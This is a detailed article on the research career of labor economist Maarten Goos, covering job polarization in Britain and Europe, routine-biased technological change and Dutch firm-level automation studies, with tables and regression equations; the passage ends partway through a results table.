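# The career of Maarten Goos, labor economist of technology

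## Doctoral work at the London School of Economics and the finding of job polarization in Britain, 1999 to 2007

Maarten Goos is a labor economist who studies how technology changes jobs and pay. He is best known for showing, with Alan Manning of the London School of Economics (LSE), that British employment was growing in the best-paid and the worst-paid occupations and shrinking in those in between. The finding dates from his years as a doctoral student, and he now holds a chair at Utrecht University in the Netherlands.

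### What economists believed around 2000

Wage inequality began to rise in Britain and the United States at the end of the 1970s. Around 2000, most labor economists attributed this to skill-biased technological change, the hypothesis that new technology raises demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. The evidence seemed strong. Graduates' relative pay was rising even as their numbers grew, which suggests that demand for them was growing faster than supply. Manufacturing industries of all kinds were also shifting from manual to non-manual workers, so they seemed to share a cause. In *Wage Inequality, Technology and Trade*, Van Reenen (2011) still attributed a good part of the rise in inequality to technology that raised demand for skill faster than supply grew.

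If the hypothesis holds for the whole range of jobs, employment growth should rise steadily with skill, from the lowest-paid jobs to the highest-paid.

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed a different account in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, based on tasks instead of skill levels. Machines can take over routine tasks, which are manual or mental tasks that someone can specify as steps for a machine to follow, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. They could not yet take over non-routine tasks. These include managing people and professional judgment, but also filling shelves, which needs only the hand-eye coordination that nearly everybody has and machines lacked. Economists now use the name routine-biased technological change for the hypothesis that technology replaces labor in tasks that follow explicit rules, wherever these lie in the wage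 distribution. Goos and Manning used an older name in 2007, the routinization hypothesis.

### From Leuven to London

Goos took his first degrees in economics at the University of Leuven in Belgium and stayed on as a researcher. His entry in the researchportal.be directory, *Maarten Goos*, dates his time in the economics department from October 1999 to September 2001. His work there with Jozef Konings concerned pay but not technology. In *Does Rent-Sharing Exist in Belgium?*, Goos and Konings (2000) asked whether firms that earn more profit share some of it with their workers, and were the first to study this in Belgium using firm-level data. They found that workers' income rose with profits, though only after some years. The elasticity was about 0.1, so a firm whose profit per worker rose by 10% ended up paying about 1% more.

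The next few years are harder to date. Cedefop's *Maarten Goos*, a speaker's biography from the European Union's agency for vocational training, lists without years a research post at the LSE's Centre for Economic Performance (CEP), a visiting fellowship in the Industrial Relations Section at Princeton and an assistant professorship at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The LSE dates his doctoral thesis to 2005, while TPRI's *Maarten Goos*, a later biography from a research group at Boston University, dates his PhD to 2006. By February 2006 he was back in Leuven.

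Manning became Goos's most important collaborator. He had been a professor at the LSE since 1997, ran the CEP's labor market research from 2000, and wrote a good deal about minimum wages and employers' power to set pay. According to his curriculum vitae (Manning, 2020), he also directed the economics department's PhD program from 1999 to 2004. He may have supervised Goos, but neither the curriculum vitae nor the LSE's record of the thesis lists a supervisor. The two published a book chapter, Goos and Manning (2003), in *McJobs and MacJobs*, and in the same year released the first version of the paper for which both became known in this field.

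### Where routine jobs lie

In *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, Goos and Manning (2004) asked where routine jobs fall in the wage distribution, a question Autor, Levy and Murnane had not pursued. They used American data for this step. Autor, Levy and Murnane had converted the US Dictionary of Occupational Titles' ratings of the tasks in each occupation into scores from 0 to 10 for five kinds of task. Goos and Manning matched the 1977 scores to American workers' 1983 wages, divided the workers into thirds by pay, and counted how many in each third had jobs that scored above average.

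| Share of workers in jobs needing an above-average amount of the task | Lowest-paid third | Middle third | Highest-paid third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | 17% | 48% | 88% |
| Non-routine interactive | 3% | 14% | 59% |
| Routine cognitive | 37% | 63% | 43% |
| Routine manual | 28% | 58% | 35% |
| Non-routine manual | 49% | 33% | 31% |

Routine work was concentrated in middle-paid occupations. If machines take over routine tasks, the employment share of these occupations should fall while the shares of the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations grow, a pattern called job polarization. Both hypotheses imply growth in the highest-paid occupations, but they differ on the lowest-paid, so changes in the employment share of the lowest-paid occupations can be used to test one hypothesis against the other.

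The pattern is less clear at the bottom of the pay scale than at the top. Only about half of the lowest-paid workers had jobs heavy in non-routine manual tasks, and more than a third had jobs heavy in routine cognitive ones. Goos and Manning also had to assume that British occupations involved much the same tasks as American ones.

### Lousy and lovely jobs, step by step

For Britain they used two surveys with different faults. Each April, the New Earnings Survey collected data from employers on the pay, hours and occupation of workers whose National Insurance numbers ended in 14. It was large, but it missed many part-timers with low weekly earnings and many people who had just changed jobs. The Labour Force Survey was much smaller and recorded no wages until 1993, but it was closer to a random sample. For the main results, they therefore took wages from the New Earnings Survey and employment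 counts from the Labour Force Survey, then checked those results using the New Earnings Survey alone.

The paper defines a "job" as a detailed occupation, which gives about 370 jobs. A second definition is an occupation within a broad industry, so a clerk in a bank and a clerk in a factory have different jobs, which gives about 1,600. The choice of definition made little difference to the results.

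Goos and Manning then ranked occupations by quality, which they measured by the median wage in 1979, the start of the period. They found similar results when they used the wage at the end. They divided the ranked occupations into ten groups, each holding a tenth of the workers, and looked at how each group's share of employment had changed by 1999. The top two groups had grown a great deal, the bottom group had grown less, and the middle had shrunk.

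The fastest-growing occupation of any size was care assistant, a low-paid job that grew from about 104,000 workers to 539,000. Software engineers came second, with a fivefold increase. Seven of the ten fastest-growing occupations were well paid, mostly in computing, finance and management. The other three were care assistants, educational assistants and hospital ward assistants. The steepest falls were mainly in manufacturing and mining, including grinding machine setters (down 86%) and foundry laborers (down 83%), and most of these jobs had paid around the median. Coalface workers, down 93%, were an exception, since in 1979 they had earned more than software engineers.

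Growth among the lowest-paid occupations was uneven. Of the ten lowest-paid occupations of a reasonable size, six grew, including shelf fillers (up 95%) and bar staff (up 58%). Cleaners, kitchen porters, hairdressers and petrol pump attendants each shrank by a fifth or more. Together the ten grew by about 15%, only slightly faster than employment as a whole (12%), but even this modest growth in "lousy" jobs is a problem for the theory of skill-biased technological change.

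### The regression

To test the pattern across many definitions at once, Goos and Manning fitted an equation:

Δn = β₀ + β₁w + β₂w²

Here Δn is the change in the logarithm of employment in a job, and w is the logarithm of the job's initial median wage. Skill-biased technological change predicts that employment growth rises with the initial wage across the whole wage range. A negative β₁ and a positive β₂ produce a U-shaped curve.

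For example, if β₁ is −4, β₂ is 2 and the constant is left out, the two terms add up to −1.5 at w = 0.5 (−2 + 0.5), −2 at w = 1 (−4 + 2), and −1.5 at w = 1.5 (−6 + 4.5). The sum falls at low wages, then rises once the squared term grows faster than the negative term falls. The bottom of the U is where the slope, β₁ + 2β₂w, is zero, which is at w = −β₁/(2β₂), or 4/4 = 1 here.

The estimates for men and women together were −4.541 and 2.107, each more than six times its standard error. They put the turning point at a log wage of 4.541/(2 × 2.107), or about 1.08. This corresponds to an hourly wage of about 2.94 on the paper's scale, a little below the 1979 median of 3.05 for all workers. About 53% of workers had jobs on the falling side of the curve, so the left arm of the U reflects actual jobs and is not just a by-product of fitting a quadratic. The right arm is taller because the highest wages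 lay further from the turning point than the lowest. Goos and Manning also described the shape as a J.

The U-shaped pattern held in most of the checks. It appeared in both surveys, and also when counting hours instead of workers, which matters because many of the new low-paid jobs were part-time. However, counting hours reduced the share on the falling side of the U to 28% in the Labour Force Survey data when jobs were defined by occupation alone. The pattern was clear for men but weaker for women, and for women it was not statistically significant when jobs were defined by occupation alone. The weaker pattern among women counts against the idea that polarization came from women taking low-paid work.

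A different method gave a similar result. Because pay varies widely within occupations, Goos and Manning also estimated how much labor each occupation drew from each percentile of the 1976 wage distribution, and used this to project later employment at each percentile. Predicted employment rose below the 11th percentile and above the 86th, and fell in between.

### Answering the evidence for skill-biased change

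The paper had to account for the evidence behind the older hypothesis, including the shift to non-manual work. Goos and Manning showed that the manual/non-manual split is too coarse, because it groups clerks with managers, whose share of employment changed very differently. They divided each occupation's change in employment share into a within-industry part, from industries changing their mix of occupations, and a between-industry part, from industries growing or shrinking. Managers gained 5.6 percentage points between 1979 and 1999, nearly all of it within industries. Clerical workers lost 5.4 points within industries, as one would expect if computers were doing their work, but gained 3.3 points because the economy was moving toward services, which employ many clerks.

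Workers became better educated in nearly every job, including the worst ones, and this was harder to explain. Technology may have been raising the skill each job required, in which case skill-biased change was happening within occupations, where ranking jobs by wage could not reveal it. Or there may have been more educated people and fewer middling jobs, so that some educated people had to take worse jobs. The American task scores supported the second explanation, since skill requirements within low-paid occupations were mostly flat or falling. British surveys from 1986 and 2001 were more ambiguous. Employers were asking for higher qualifications in every broad occupation group, but more workers also said they did not need those qualifications to do the job. Goos and Manning admitted that the two sources did not fully agree, and the question remained unresolved.

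### Inequality, and a problem with wages

Goos and Manning estimated how much of the rise in wage inequality polarization could explain. They took the workers of 1976, kept their wages fixed, and reweighted them so that each job had the number of workers it had in later years. Any rise in inequality in this hypothetical workforce comes only from the changing mix of jobs. In the published version, *Lousy and lovely jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2007), that change accounts for one-third of the rise in the gap between the median wage and the 10th percentile, and one-half of the rise in the gap between the 90th percentile and the median (both measured in logarithms). In the 2004 version, they also let the median wage in each job change as it actually had, which raised the shares to 51% and 79%.

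That second step exposes the main difficulty, which the authors raised themselves. Pay had grown faster in jobs that were better to begin with, so wages in the worst jobs fell relative to wages in the middle. But if technology was shifting demand from middling jobs to lousy ones, an ordinary competitive market would normally have raised relative wages in the lousy jobs along with employment.

One possible explanation is a change in labor supply, with more people who typically do low-paid work entering the labor force. Goos and Manning tested this by holding fixed the mix of jobs within each age and sex group and letting only the sizes of the groups change. The resulting curve had the right shape but less than a fifth of the curvature. Immigration was too small to matter much, since the foreign-born share of the labor force rose only from 7.3% to 8.9% over the 1980s. More education should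 have reduced the supply of workers for low-paid jobs.

Goos and Manning's explanation was that the labor market may not be competitive. Unions had declined, minimum wages (never strong in Britain) had weakened, and the government had tied welfare benefits to prices instead of wages. These changes could have pushed down pay at the bottom regardless of demand. The explanation is plausible and fits Manning's other work, but they offered it as a suggestion and left the testing to another paper. The evidence for routine-biased change is therefore much stronger for the number of jobs than for their pay. They acknowledge in the abstract of the 2007 article that "other factors may also be important."

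Many economists have nevertheless read the article. By October 2025, the database EconPapers had counted 1,242 citations of Goos and Manning (2007).

### What later British data add

Holmes and Mayhew (2012), in *The Changing Shape of the UK Job Market*, repeated the exercise for 1981 to 2008 and found much the same pattern in occupations. Measured in hours worked, the combined employment share of the lowest-paid tenth and the two highest-paid tenths of occupations rose from 30% to 53%, while that of the third to eighth tenths fell from 58% to 40%. Routine manual occupations lost half their employment share. Growth was again weaker at the bottom than at the top, and less marked than people sometimes suggest.

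Holmes and Mayhew found much less polarization in wages. Many jobs still paid middling wages but now had better titles. The share of retail and wholesale managers earning under £400 a week, adjusted for inflation, rose from 37% in 2000 to 58% in 2008. Ranking jobs by initial wage counts all these managers as having good jobs, because managers used to be well paid. Holmes and Mayhew also found that the decline of unions affected earnings at the bottom far more than the shift toward low-wage non-routine work did, which supports the explanation that Goos and Manning had only sketched.

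Their results do not contradict the 2007 finding about occupations, but they are a reason not to treat it as a finding about earnings or as evidence that Britain had run out of middle-income work.

Manning has been cautious about projecting the pattern into the future. The abstract of his *Lovely and lousy jobs* (2013) credits him with coining the term "job polarization" and adds that there is no reason to think technology will always displace middle-skill jobs. Routine work happened to be in the middle of the wage distribution when computers arrived, but the hypothesis does not require it to stay there.

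### The rest of the thesis

"Lousy and Lovely Jobs" is the first of four chapters in Goos's doctoral thesis, *Technology and regulation as determinants of employment rigidities and wage inequality* (Goos, 2005). The second grew out of *Sinking the blues* (Goos, 2004), a CEP discussion paper on American states' Sunday closing laws. When lawmakers let shops open on Sunday, employment, revenue and the number of shops all rose in the industries concerned, and possibly fell in retail industries whose rules had not changed. Goos explained this with a model in which consumers like to shop on Sundays and new shops can enter the market easily. The third chapter is about the college premium, the extra pay that graduates earn. A slowdown in college attainment among people born between 1955 and 1970 helped to push the premium and wage inequality up after 1980. British universities then expanded quickly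 between 1988 and 1994, and graduates born between 1970 and 1976 earned a smaller premium than those before them. This explanation is based on the supply of graduates and assumes steady growth in demand for them, so Goos had not entirely given up the older way of thinking about skill. The last chapter compares how manufacturing firms in Belgium, France, Italy and Britain created and destroyed jobs in the 1990s. Job destruction varied more with the business cycle in Britain than on the Continent. Over the longer run, a firm's country mattered but its industry did not, most likely because labor regulations differed between countries.

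## Leuven and the evidence from sixteen European countries, 2006 to 2015

In October 2006 Goos joined the Research Centre of Monetary and Information Economics at KU Leuven, where he had studied. Cedefop's biography lists him as an assistant professor there. According to researchportal.be, his Leuven affiliation ended in August 2018, some time after he moved to Utrecht.

At Leuven he began working with Anna Salomons, a colleague at the university's Center for Economic Studies. In their first joint paper, *Dangerous liaisons* (2007), they proposed a social network model to explain the gender wage gap. By 2011 Salomons also had a post at Utrecht, where Goos later joined her.

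Their larger project, with Alan Manning, began from a doubt that the British finding applied more widely. Wage inequality had risen very sharply in both Britain and the United States, so job polarization might have been peculiar to economies like these. Continental Europe had the same technology, but most of its countries had not seen a similar rise in inequality.

### The pattern in sixteen countries

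Goos, Manning and Salomons gave a first answer in *Job Polarization in Europe* (2009). They presented it at the American Economic Association's January meeting in San Francisco, in a session chaired by Frank Levy, who had helped propose the routinization hypothesis. They used the European Union Labour Force Survey for fifteen countries and social security records for Germany, and measured employment in weekly hours. They ranked 21 broad occupations by average European pay in 1993 and grouped them as the four lowest-paid, the nine in the middle and the eight highest-paid.

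The final version of the project, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, extended the data to 2010.

| Occupations | Share of hours, 1993 | Change 1993–2006, percentage points | Change 1993–2010, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lowest-paid | 22% | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| Nine middle-paid | 46% | −7.8 | −9.3 |
| Eight highest-paid | 32% | +6.2 | +5.6 |

The last two columns differ partly because the later figures cover four more years and partly because they pool all workers, so large countries count for more. The earlier figures are a simple average of the sixteen countries.

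The middle-paid share of employment fell in all sixteen countries between 1993 and 2006, with declines ranging from 1 percentage point in Portugal to almost 15 in Austria. The lowest-paid share also fell in Austria, Denmark, France, Italy and Luxembourg, and the highest-paid share fell in Portugal, Ireland and (barely) Finland. In the other eight countries, including Britain, Germany and Spain, the lowest-paid and highest-paid shares both grew. Goos and colleagues called polarization pervasive because they tested whether each end had grown relative to the middle, a looser standard that nearly every country meets.

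Growth in low-paid work was also limited to a few occupations. According to the online appendix to the 2014 article, it came from personal and protective service workers (up 2.4 percentage points) and from a group that includes cleaners and doorkeepers (up 2.0). The shares of shop staff and laborers fell slightly.

### Looking for the cause

In their 2009 paper, Goos, Manning and Salomons tested several explanations in a single regression. They used O*NET, a US government database, to rate each occupation on routine tasks, abstract tasks such as solving complex problems, and service tasks such as caring for others. They also included each occupation's wage, its average level of education to represent skill-biased technological change, and a measure of offshoring, the moving of tasks to workers in another country.

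Hours worked grew about 1% a year faster in occupations one standard deviation higher in abstract tasks, and about 0.7% a year slower in those one standard deviation higher in routine tasks. Nothing else had a statistically significant effect. Education had the effect that skill-biased change implies only when the regression left out the task measures. Because service tasks had no clear effect, the regression gives stronger evidence about which jobs declined than about why low-paid service jobs grew.

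Manning had suggested another possible explanation in a 2004 lecture, where he argued that low-skill workers increasingly depend on serving the rich. He describes the idea on his LSE page, *papers on job polarization*, as a "bit of a mad one really." If he was right, countries with more wage inequality should have more low-paid work, but the 2009 data showed no statistically significant link. Later versions of the project tested the same idea through consumer spending and found little sign that rising incomes or inequality had shifted demand toward the industries that employ low-paid workers.

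In a longer working paper, *Explaining Job Polarization* (2011), Goos, Manning and Salomons also considered wage-setting institutions, such as minimum wages and collective bargaining. These could change the mix of jobs by changing what each kind of worker costs. But relative pay in Europe had hardly followed the changes in employment. Between 1993 and 2006, average real pay rose by 11.7% for cleaners and similar workers and by 7.3% for corporate managers. Across occupations, pay growth was not reliably related to routineness or offshoring. When Goos and his coauthors held relative wages fixed, their model still produced most of the observed polarization.

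They concluded that institutions had played little role in the change in jobs. The test is indirect, because institutions enter the analysis only through wages and the equations contain no measure of union strength or minimum wages. They also suggested that European institutions may have kept wages from responding to technology. If so, institutions mattered a good deal for pay even if they did not cause the change in jobs.

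### How the model works

The 2011 paper illustrates the main idea with an example adapted from Paul Krugman. A hamburger needs one bun and one patty. Someone invents a way to make patties with half the workers, and patty-makers lose jobs. But hamburgers are now cheaper, so people buy more. Bakeries hire more bun-makers, and fewer patty-makers lose their jobs than would have if sales had stayed the same. A study that looks only at patty-making misses both effects.

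In the 2014 model, each industry makes its output by combining tasks, and industries differ in how much of each task they use. Each task combines the labor of one occupation with another input, which can be machinery or labor abroad. The cost of that other input falls faster in tasks that are more routine or offshorable, so firms use more of it and less domestic labor. Costs and prices then fall in industries that rely heavily on such tasks, and those industries sell more, which offsets part of the job losses.

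For a given level of output, this gives the following demand for labor:

log N = −[(1 − κ) + κη] log w + (1 − η)(1 − κ)(γ₁R + γ₂F)t + η log c + log Y + (η − 1) log β + ε

- N is the hours worked in an occupation, within one industry, country and year, and w is the occupation's wage.
- R is the occupation's routineness and F its offshorability. Both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across occupations.
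- t is time in years. γ₁ and γ₂ are the yearly changes in the (log) cost of the other input for each unit of R and F, and are negative if that cost is falling.
- κ is labor's share of the cost of a task.
- η is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how readily an industry replaces one task with another when their relative costs change.
- c is the industry's marginal cost, Y its output, and β reflects how heavily it uses the task. ε is an error term.

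The sign of the second term depends on which of two effects is stronger. Cheaper machines lead firms to replace workers within a routine task, but they also make the task cheaper, so the industry uses more of it. If η is below 1, the first effect is stronger and routine employment falls.

The 2014 article measured routineness with data from the older Dictionary of Occupational Titles. An occupation scores high if it involves many routine tasks relative to abstract and manual ones. The article measured offshorability with ratings by trained coders, which were checked against 415 news reports of companies moving work abroad, including one about an Austrian seatbelt factory whose production went to the Czech Republic and Poland. Both measures are fixed for each occupation, so the model assumes a steady trend and cannot capture a job that becomes easier to automate or offshore partway through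 the period.

In one set of appendix estimates, Goos and colleagues found that hours in an occupation one standard deviation more routine grew 1.06 percentage points a year more slowly (standard error 0.16). Over seventeen years, that would leave it about 17% smaller than an otherwise similar occupation. The estimate for offshorability was positive, contrary to expectation, at 0.18 percentage points a year, but it was not distinguishable from zero. When they left routineness out, offshorability had a negative effect of about 0.4 percentage points a year. The two measures have a correlation of 0.46, so some of that effect is probably due to routineness.

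In the same estimates, η is 0.66, and a separate equation for consumer demand gives a price elasticity of 0.42. If an industry's costs and prices fall by 1%, it needs 0.66% less labor for a given output, other things equal, but it also sells 0.42% more, so its employment falls by about 0.24%. Employment in routine-heavy industries therefore falls even as their output grows.

The data leave parts of this mechanism uncertain. In its general form, the model requires that workers and machines substitute for each other within a task more easily than tasks substitute for one another. The elasticity within tasks is estimated in the appendix at about 0.79, which exceeds η, the elasticity between tasks, by less than the standard error of either estimate. The 2011 paper's estimate was 1.20 or 9.09, depending on the method. The offset from higher sales is just as uncertain. In 2011, letting output respond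 reduced the predicted fall in the middle-paid share from 10.9 points to 8.3 with one set of estimates, but only from 5.82 to 5.75 with the set the authors preferred. They estimated the slower growth of routine occupations directly, so that result does not depend on these parameters.

### Change within and between industries

The model implies that polarization occurs both within industries, as firms employ a smaller proportion of routine workers, and between industries, as employment moves away from those that rely heavily on routine work.

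For example, suppose an economy has 100 workers, 50 in factories and 50 in services. Middle-paid jobs make up 40% of factory employment and 20% of service employment, so there are 20 + 10 = 30 of them. Later these shares fall to 30% and 10%, and ten jobs move from factories to services. That leaves 12 middle-paid jobs in factories (30% of 40) and 6 in services (10% of 60), so their share of all employment has fallen by 12 percentage points, from 30% to 18%. If the industries had kept their original sizes, there would have been 15 + 5 = 20 middle-paid jobs, a fall of 10 points. This is the within-industry part of the decline, and the other 2 points are the between-industry part.

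The appendix makes this comparison for 1993 to 2010, with predictions based on routineness alone. All figures are in percentage points.

| Occupations | Actual, within | Predicted, within | Actual, between | Predicted, between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lowest-paid | +1.66 | +0.09 | +1.99 | +2.30 |
| Nine middle-paid | −4.77 | −3.65 | −4.50 | −3.19 |
| Eight highest-paid | +3.11 | +3.56 | +2.51 | +0.90 |

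In total, routineness accounts for 74% of the fall in the middle, 79% of the rise at the top and 65% of the rise at the bottom. Offshorability alone accounts for 28%, 6% and 62%. The measures overlap, so the two sets of percentages cannot be added together.

The model predicts changes in middle-paid occupations well, both within and between industries. For the lowest-paid occupations, the growth it predicts comes almost entirely from the expansion of service industries, and it misses nearly all of the growth within industries. It is also less accurate for single occupations than for groups, where some of the errors cancel out. It predicts that drivers and building workers would gain employment share, though both lost it, and that office clerks would lose 3.6 percentage points, though they lost 2.1.

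### How general is polarization?

Critics writing on VoxEU, an economics website, argue that the dominant trend in Western Europe is upgrading, with by far the strongest growth among managers and professionals. They also say that the least-skilled jobs tend to be the most routine. If so, technology that replaces routine work would mostly eliminate the worst jobs rather than those in the middle, and the result would look like skill-biased change.

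Fernández Macías and Hurley (2017) reached a similar conclusion about skills in *Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe*. They argued that routine is hard to define and measure. Using their own measure of tasks, they found that routine work was not concentrated in mid-skilled jobs in the way the hypothesis requires.

Goos's papers with his coauthors show how much the choice of measure matters. Office work is a standard example of routine work, yet the 2011 O*NET index scored office clerks as less routine than waiters and care workers. In the 2014 article, which used the older dictionary, routineness accounts for more than the entire decline of clerks. The critics' account fits the 2011 index's rating of cleaners and laborers as more routine than average, but not its rating of shop staff and personal service workers as less routine.

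As in the British study, both sets of scores describe American jobs, and *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019) raises the same difficulty about using them in other countries. Goos and colleagues defended this use by showing that occupations rank similarly in pay and education across their sixteen countries, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. This suggests that the occupational categories are comparable, but it is not direct evidence about the tasks workers do.

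They also tested whether the effect of routineness differed from place to place, and found only limited evidence that it did. The effect was about the same in the 1990s and the 2000s. But "pervasive" describes its direction better than its size. In Germany, France and their neighbors, the estimated effect was 0.5% a year, less than half the 1.3% in the Nordic countries, Britain and Ireland, and this central group differed from the average at the 5% significance level.

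Other reviewers have mostly sided with Goos and his co-authors on the role of technology. In *The Routine Biased Technical Change hypothesis*, a critical review of the empirical studies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Sebastian and Biagi (2018) concluded that the prevailing literature supports the hypothesis. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work* adds evidence from European data on repetitiveness and standardization at work. Between 1995 and 2015, employment in fifteen EU countries moved away from the more routine occupations, but work itself became more routine, a change that fixed occupational scores cannot capture.

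The evidence for the decline of routine and middle-paid jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence for the growth of low-paid ones, which varied by country and which the model explains less well. Polarization may also have been limited to a particular period. *Job Polarisation has increased inequality across Western Europe* (2019), from the Brussels policy foundation FEPS, found that the trend was strong in the late 1990s and the 2000s but had since slowed.

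More recent work tends to take the decline of routine jobs as given and ask when it happens. Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine Biased Technological Change In Western Europe*, found that recessions had a sharper effect in less regulated labor markets, probably because the costs of hiring and firing fall more there during recessions. They did not test whether low-paid jobs grew, so their results do not settle the dispute over polarization. The results do suggest that institutions can affect how quickly routine jobs disappear, through employment protection rather than the wage setting that Goos, Manning and Salomons examined.

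### Other research at Leuven

Goos also worked on subjects with little connection to polarization. Researchportal.be lists a 2014 article with Patrick Van Cayseele and Bert Willekens on how platforms that match two groups of users set prices, and a 2017 article with Salomons on selection bias in course evaluations, which arises when the students who respond differ from those who do not. Two articles from 2018 are closer to his main field. One, with Jozef Konings and Marieke Vandeweyer, is about local high-tech job multipliers in Europe, the number of other jobs that each high-tech job brings to its area. The other, with Erik Buyst, is about job polarization in historical perspective. Goos also co-wrote *Economie, een inleiding* (2010), a 911-page Dutch-language introduction to economics, with six others, contributing chapters on economic growth and short-run macroeconomic equilibrium.

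## Utrecht and the study of firms and workers, 2015 to 2026

Goos became professor of Institutions and Economics at Utrecht University on September 1, 2015. According to Utrecht University's *Maarten Goos new professor of Institutions and Economics*, his task was to study how the digital revolution affects society, working with engineers, historians, lawyers and others. The chair is at the Utrecht University School of Economics and is part of the university-wide research theme Institutions for Open Societies. He gave his inaugural lecture on September 4, 2018.

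At Utrecht, he and Salomons took part in the Future of Work hub, an interdisciplinary research group. They then took up five-year chairs paid for by Instituut Gak, a Dutch foundation that funds research on social security and the labor market. Utrecht University's *Multi-year research into the changing world of work* gives the starting date as October 1 but not the year. The year was probably 2020, 2021 or 2022, because a July 2020 draft of their main paper from this period lists only Google.org as a funder, while the final version, from November 2022, also lists Instituut Gak.

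The chairs fund four projects, with two postdoctoral researchers and two PhD candidates. One project is about how quickly people find work after losing their jobs to automation, and another is about what new jobs appear. The third is about flexible employment, including how often people on flexible contracts use social security. The fourth is about how minimum wages affect employment. Goos, Manning and Salomons had earlier studied wage-setting institutions, but only indirectly.

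His current posts are less clear. In June 2026, Utrecht University's page *Prof. dr. Maarten Goos* still listed him as full professor. His Tilburg University profile lists the Utrecht professorship as an external position from September 2024 but does not give his title at Tilburg. The journal record of his 2025 article lists both universities as affiliations for him and for Salomons. Utrecht's page *Prof. dr. Anna Salomons* lists her as a professor in Tilburg's economics department. Goos is also a visiting faculty fellow at Boston University's Technology & Policy Research Initiative, according to its biography of him.

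### Jobs and the people in them

The studies of Britain and Europe counted jobs. If clerks' share of employment falls by two percentage points, firms may have dismissed clerks, older clerks may have retired without being replaced, or young people may have chosen other work. The totals look the same in each case, though the effects on the people involved are very different. The model of routine-biased technological change and offshoring could explain which occupations shrank, but not what happened to the people who had worked in them. Totals for a single firm have the same problem, since a firm can grow while replacing much of its staff.

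To follow individual workers, Goos and Salomons worked with James Bessen of TPRI and Wiljan van den Berge of the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), the Dutch government's economic research institute. They first studied firms. In *Firm-Level Automation*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found that employment and revenue grew faster at firms that automated than at those that did not. But around the time a firm automated, its employment growth slowed markedly. Both results held inside and outside manufacturing.

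Employment grew about 2% a year faster in automating firms than in other firms, but this doesn't show that automation creates jobs, because the firms that automate may be the ones that were expanding anyway. The later study of workers therefore leaves out firms that never had a burst of automation spending.

### Finding automation in company accounts

Most earlier research on automating firms studied robots and measured their use through imports, surveys or electricity consumption. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, instead used the amount Dutch firms pay outside specialists for automation services, as recorded in the firms' profit and loss accounts. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, collects this figure each year from all private non-financial firms with more than 50 employees and from a sample of smaller ones.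 The researchers linked it to administrative records that follow workers from day to day, even when they change employers.

The July 2020 draft covers 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016, which together employed close to 5 million people a year. The average firm spent about €200,000 a year on automation services, or 0.44% of its other costs. The median share was 0.16%, and almost a third of the yearly observations showed no spending. Spending per worker ranged from €245 in hotels and restaurants to €1,789 in information and communication. Automation's share of costs was nearly twice as large in firms with more than 500 workers as in firms with fewer than 20.

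Bessen and his coauthors used this spending to identify when a firm automated, not how much. A firm has a "spike" in any year when its automation costs, as a share of its average total operating costs, are at least three times its average share in all other years. For example, a firm that normally spends 1% has a spike in a year when it spends 3% or more. A firm's largest spike counts as its automation event.

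This makes sense if firms automate in bursts. A new warehouse system requires custom software, training and a reorganization of the work, and the firm cannot recover most of that money if it abandons the system. It therefore has reason to wait and then make the whole investment at once. The data fit this description, since about 29% of the firms had at least one spike in the seventeen years, and most of those had exactly one.

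The measure covers self-service checkouts and automated customer service as well as industrial machinery, but does not show which technology a firm bought. It also counts only services from outside specialists, so a firm that builds its own systems may appear not to have automated. As a check, the researchers compared it with imports of robots and other automated machines, which some of the earlier studies had used. Firms that imported more of these machines also spent more on automation services, after allowing for their total costs. But imports were close to zero in construction, hotels and several other service industries, where firms clearly spent money on automation.

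### Comparing early and late automators

The study focuses on incumbent workers, who had been with their firm for at least three years before it automated. They made up 64% of the workforce at the average firm. Most had permanent contracts, because Dutch law limited temporary contracts to three years for almost the whole period. The tenure requirement also makes it less likely that the firm had hired them with the new technology in mind.

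The researchers compared these workers with incumbents at firms that automated at least five years later. For example, they compared people at a firm that automated in 2003 with people at firms that automated in 2008 or later. Both groups worked for firms that eventually automated, but the comparison group had not yet been through it. The researchers also matched workers by industry, calendar year and income in each of the three years before the event.

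They then estimated an equation that, in slightly simplified form, is:

Y = a + Σ γₜIₜ + Σ δₜ(Iₜ × T) + λX + ε

- Y is an outcome for one worker in one year, such as annual earnings.
- a is a fixed level for each worker, which accounts for anything about the person that does not change.
- t counts years from the automation event, from three years before to four years after. Iₜ is 1 in year t and 0 otherwise. The year before the event is the baseline, so it has no term of its own.
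- γₜ is the change since the baseline year among the comparison workers.
- T is 1 for workers whose firm automates at t = 0, and 0 for the comparison workers. δₜ is therefore the additional change among workers at automating firms, which is the estimated effect of automation.
- X contains other characteristics, such as age, and ε is an error term.

Suppose both groups earn €40,000 in the baseline year. Four years after the event, the comparison workers earn €42,000 and the workers at automating firms earn €40,800. Pay has risen in both groups, but by €1,200 less at the automating firms, so δ₄ is −€1,200, or −3% of baseline earnings.

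The method gives the effect of automation only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. Their earnings moved together in the three years before the event, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because the researchers had matched them on earnings in those years. The researchers ran a more useful check by removing firms that went through mergers, takeovers or restructuring around the same time, and the results hardly changed. They also removed firms with any newcomer among their top tenth of earners, since a new manager might have changed staffing for reasons unrelated to automation. This made the effect somewhat smaller, so some of the losses may come from new managers who changed several things at once.

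### What the workers lost

The draft's main estimates cover the year of the event and the four years after it.

| Outcome for incumbent workers | Estimated effect of automation | Level among comparison workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wage income, five-year total | −10% of one year's earnings (about €4,000) | – |
| Chance of leaving the firm, fifth year | +3.9 percentage points | 8.8% |
| Days without work, five-year total | +13 days | 82 days |
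| Benefit income, five-year total | +€600 | – |
| Chance of being in early retirement, fifth year | +0.3 percentage points | 1.7% |
| Chance of being self-employed, fifth year | +0.3 percentage points | 5.2% |

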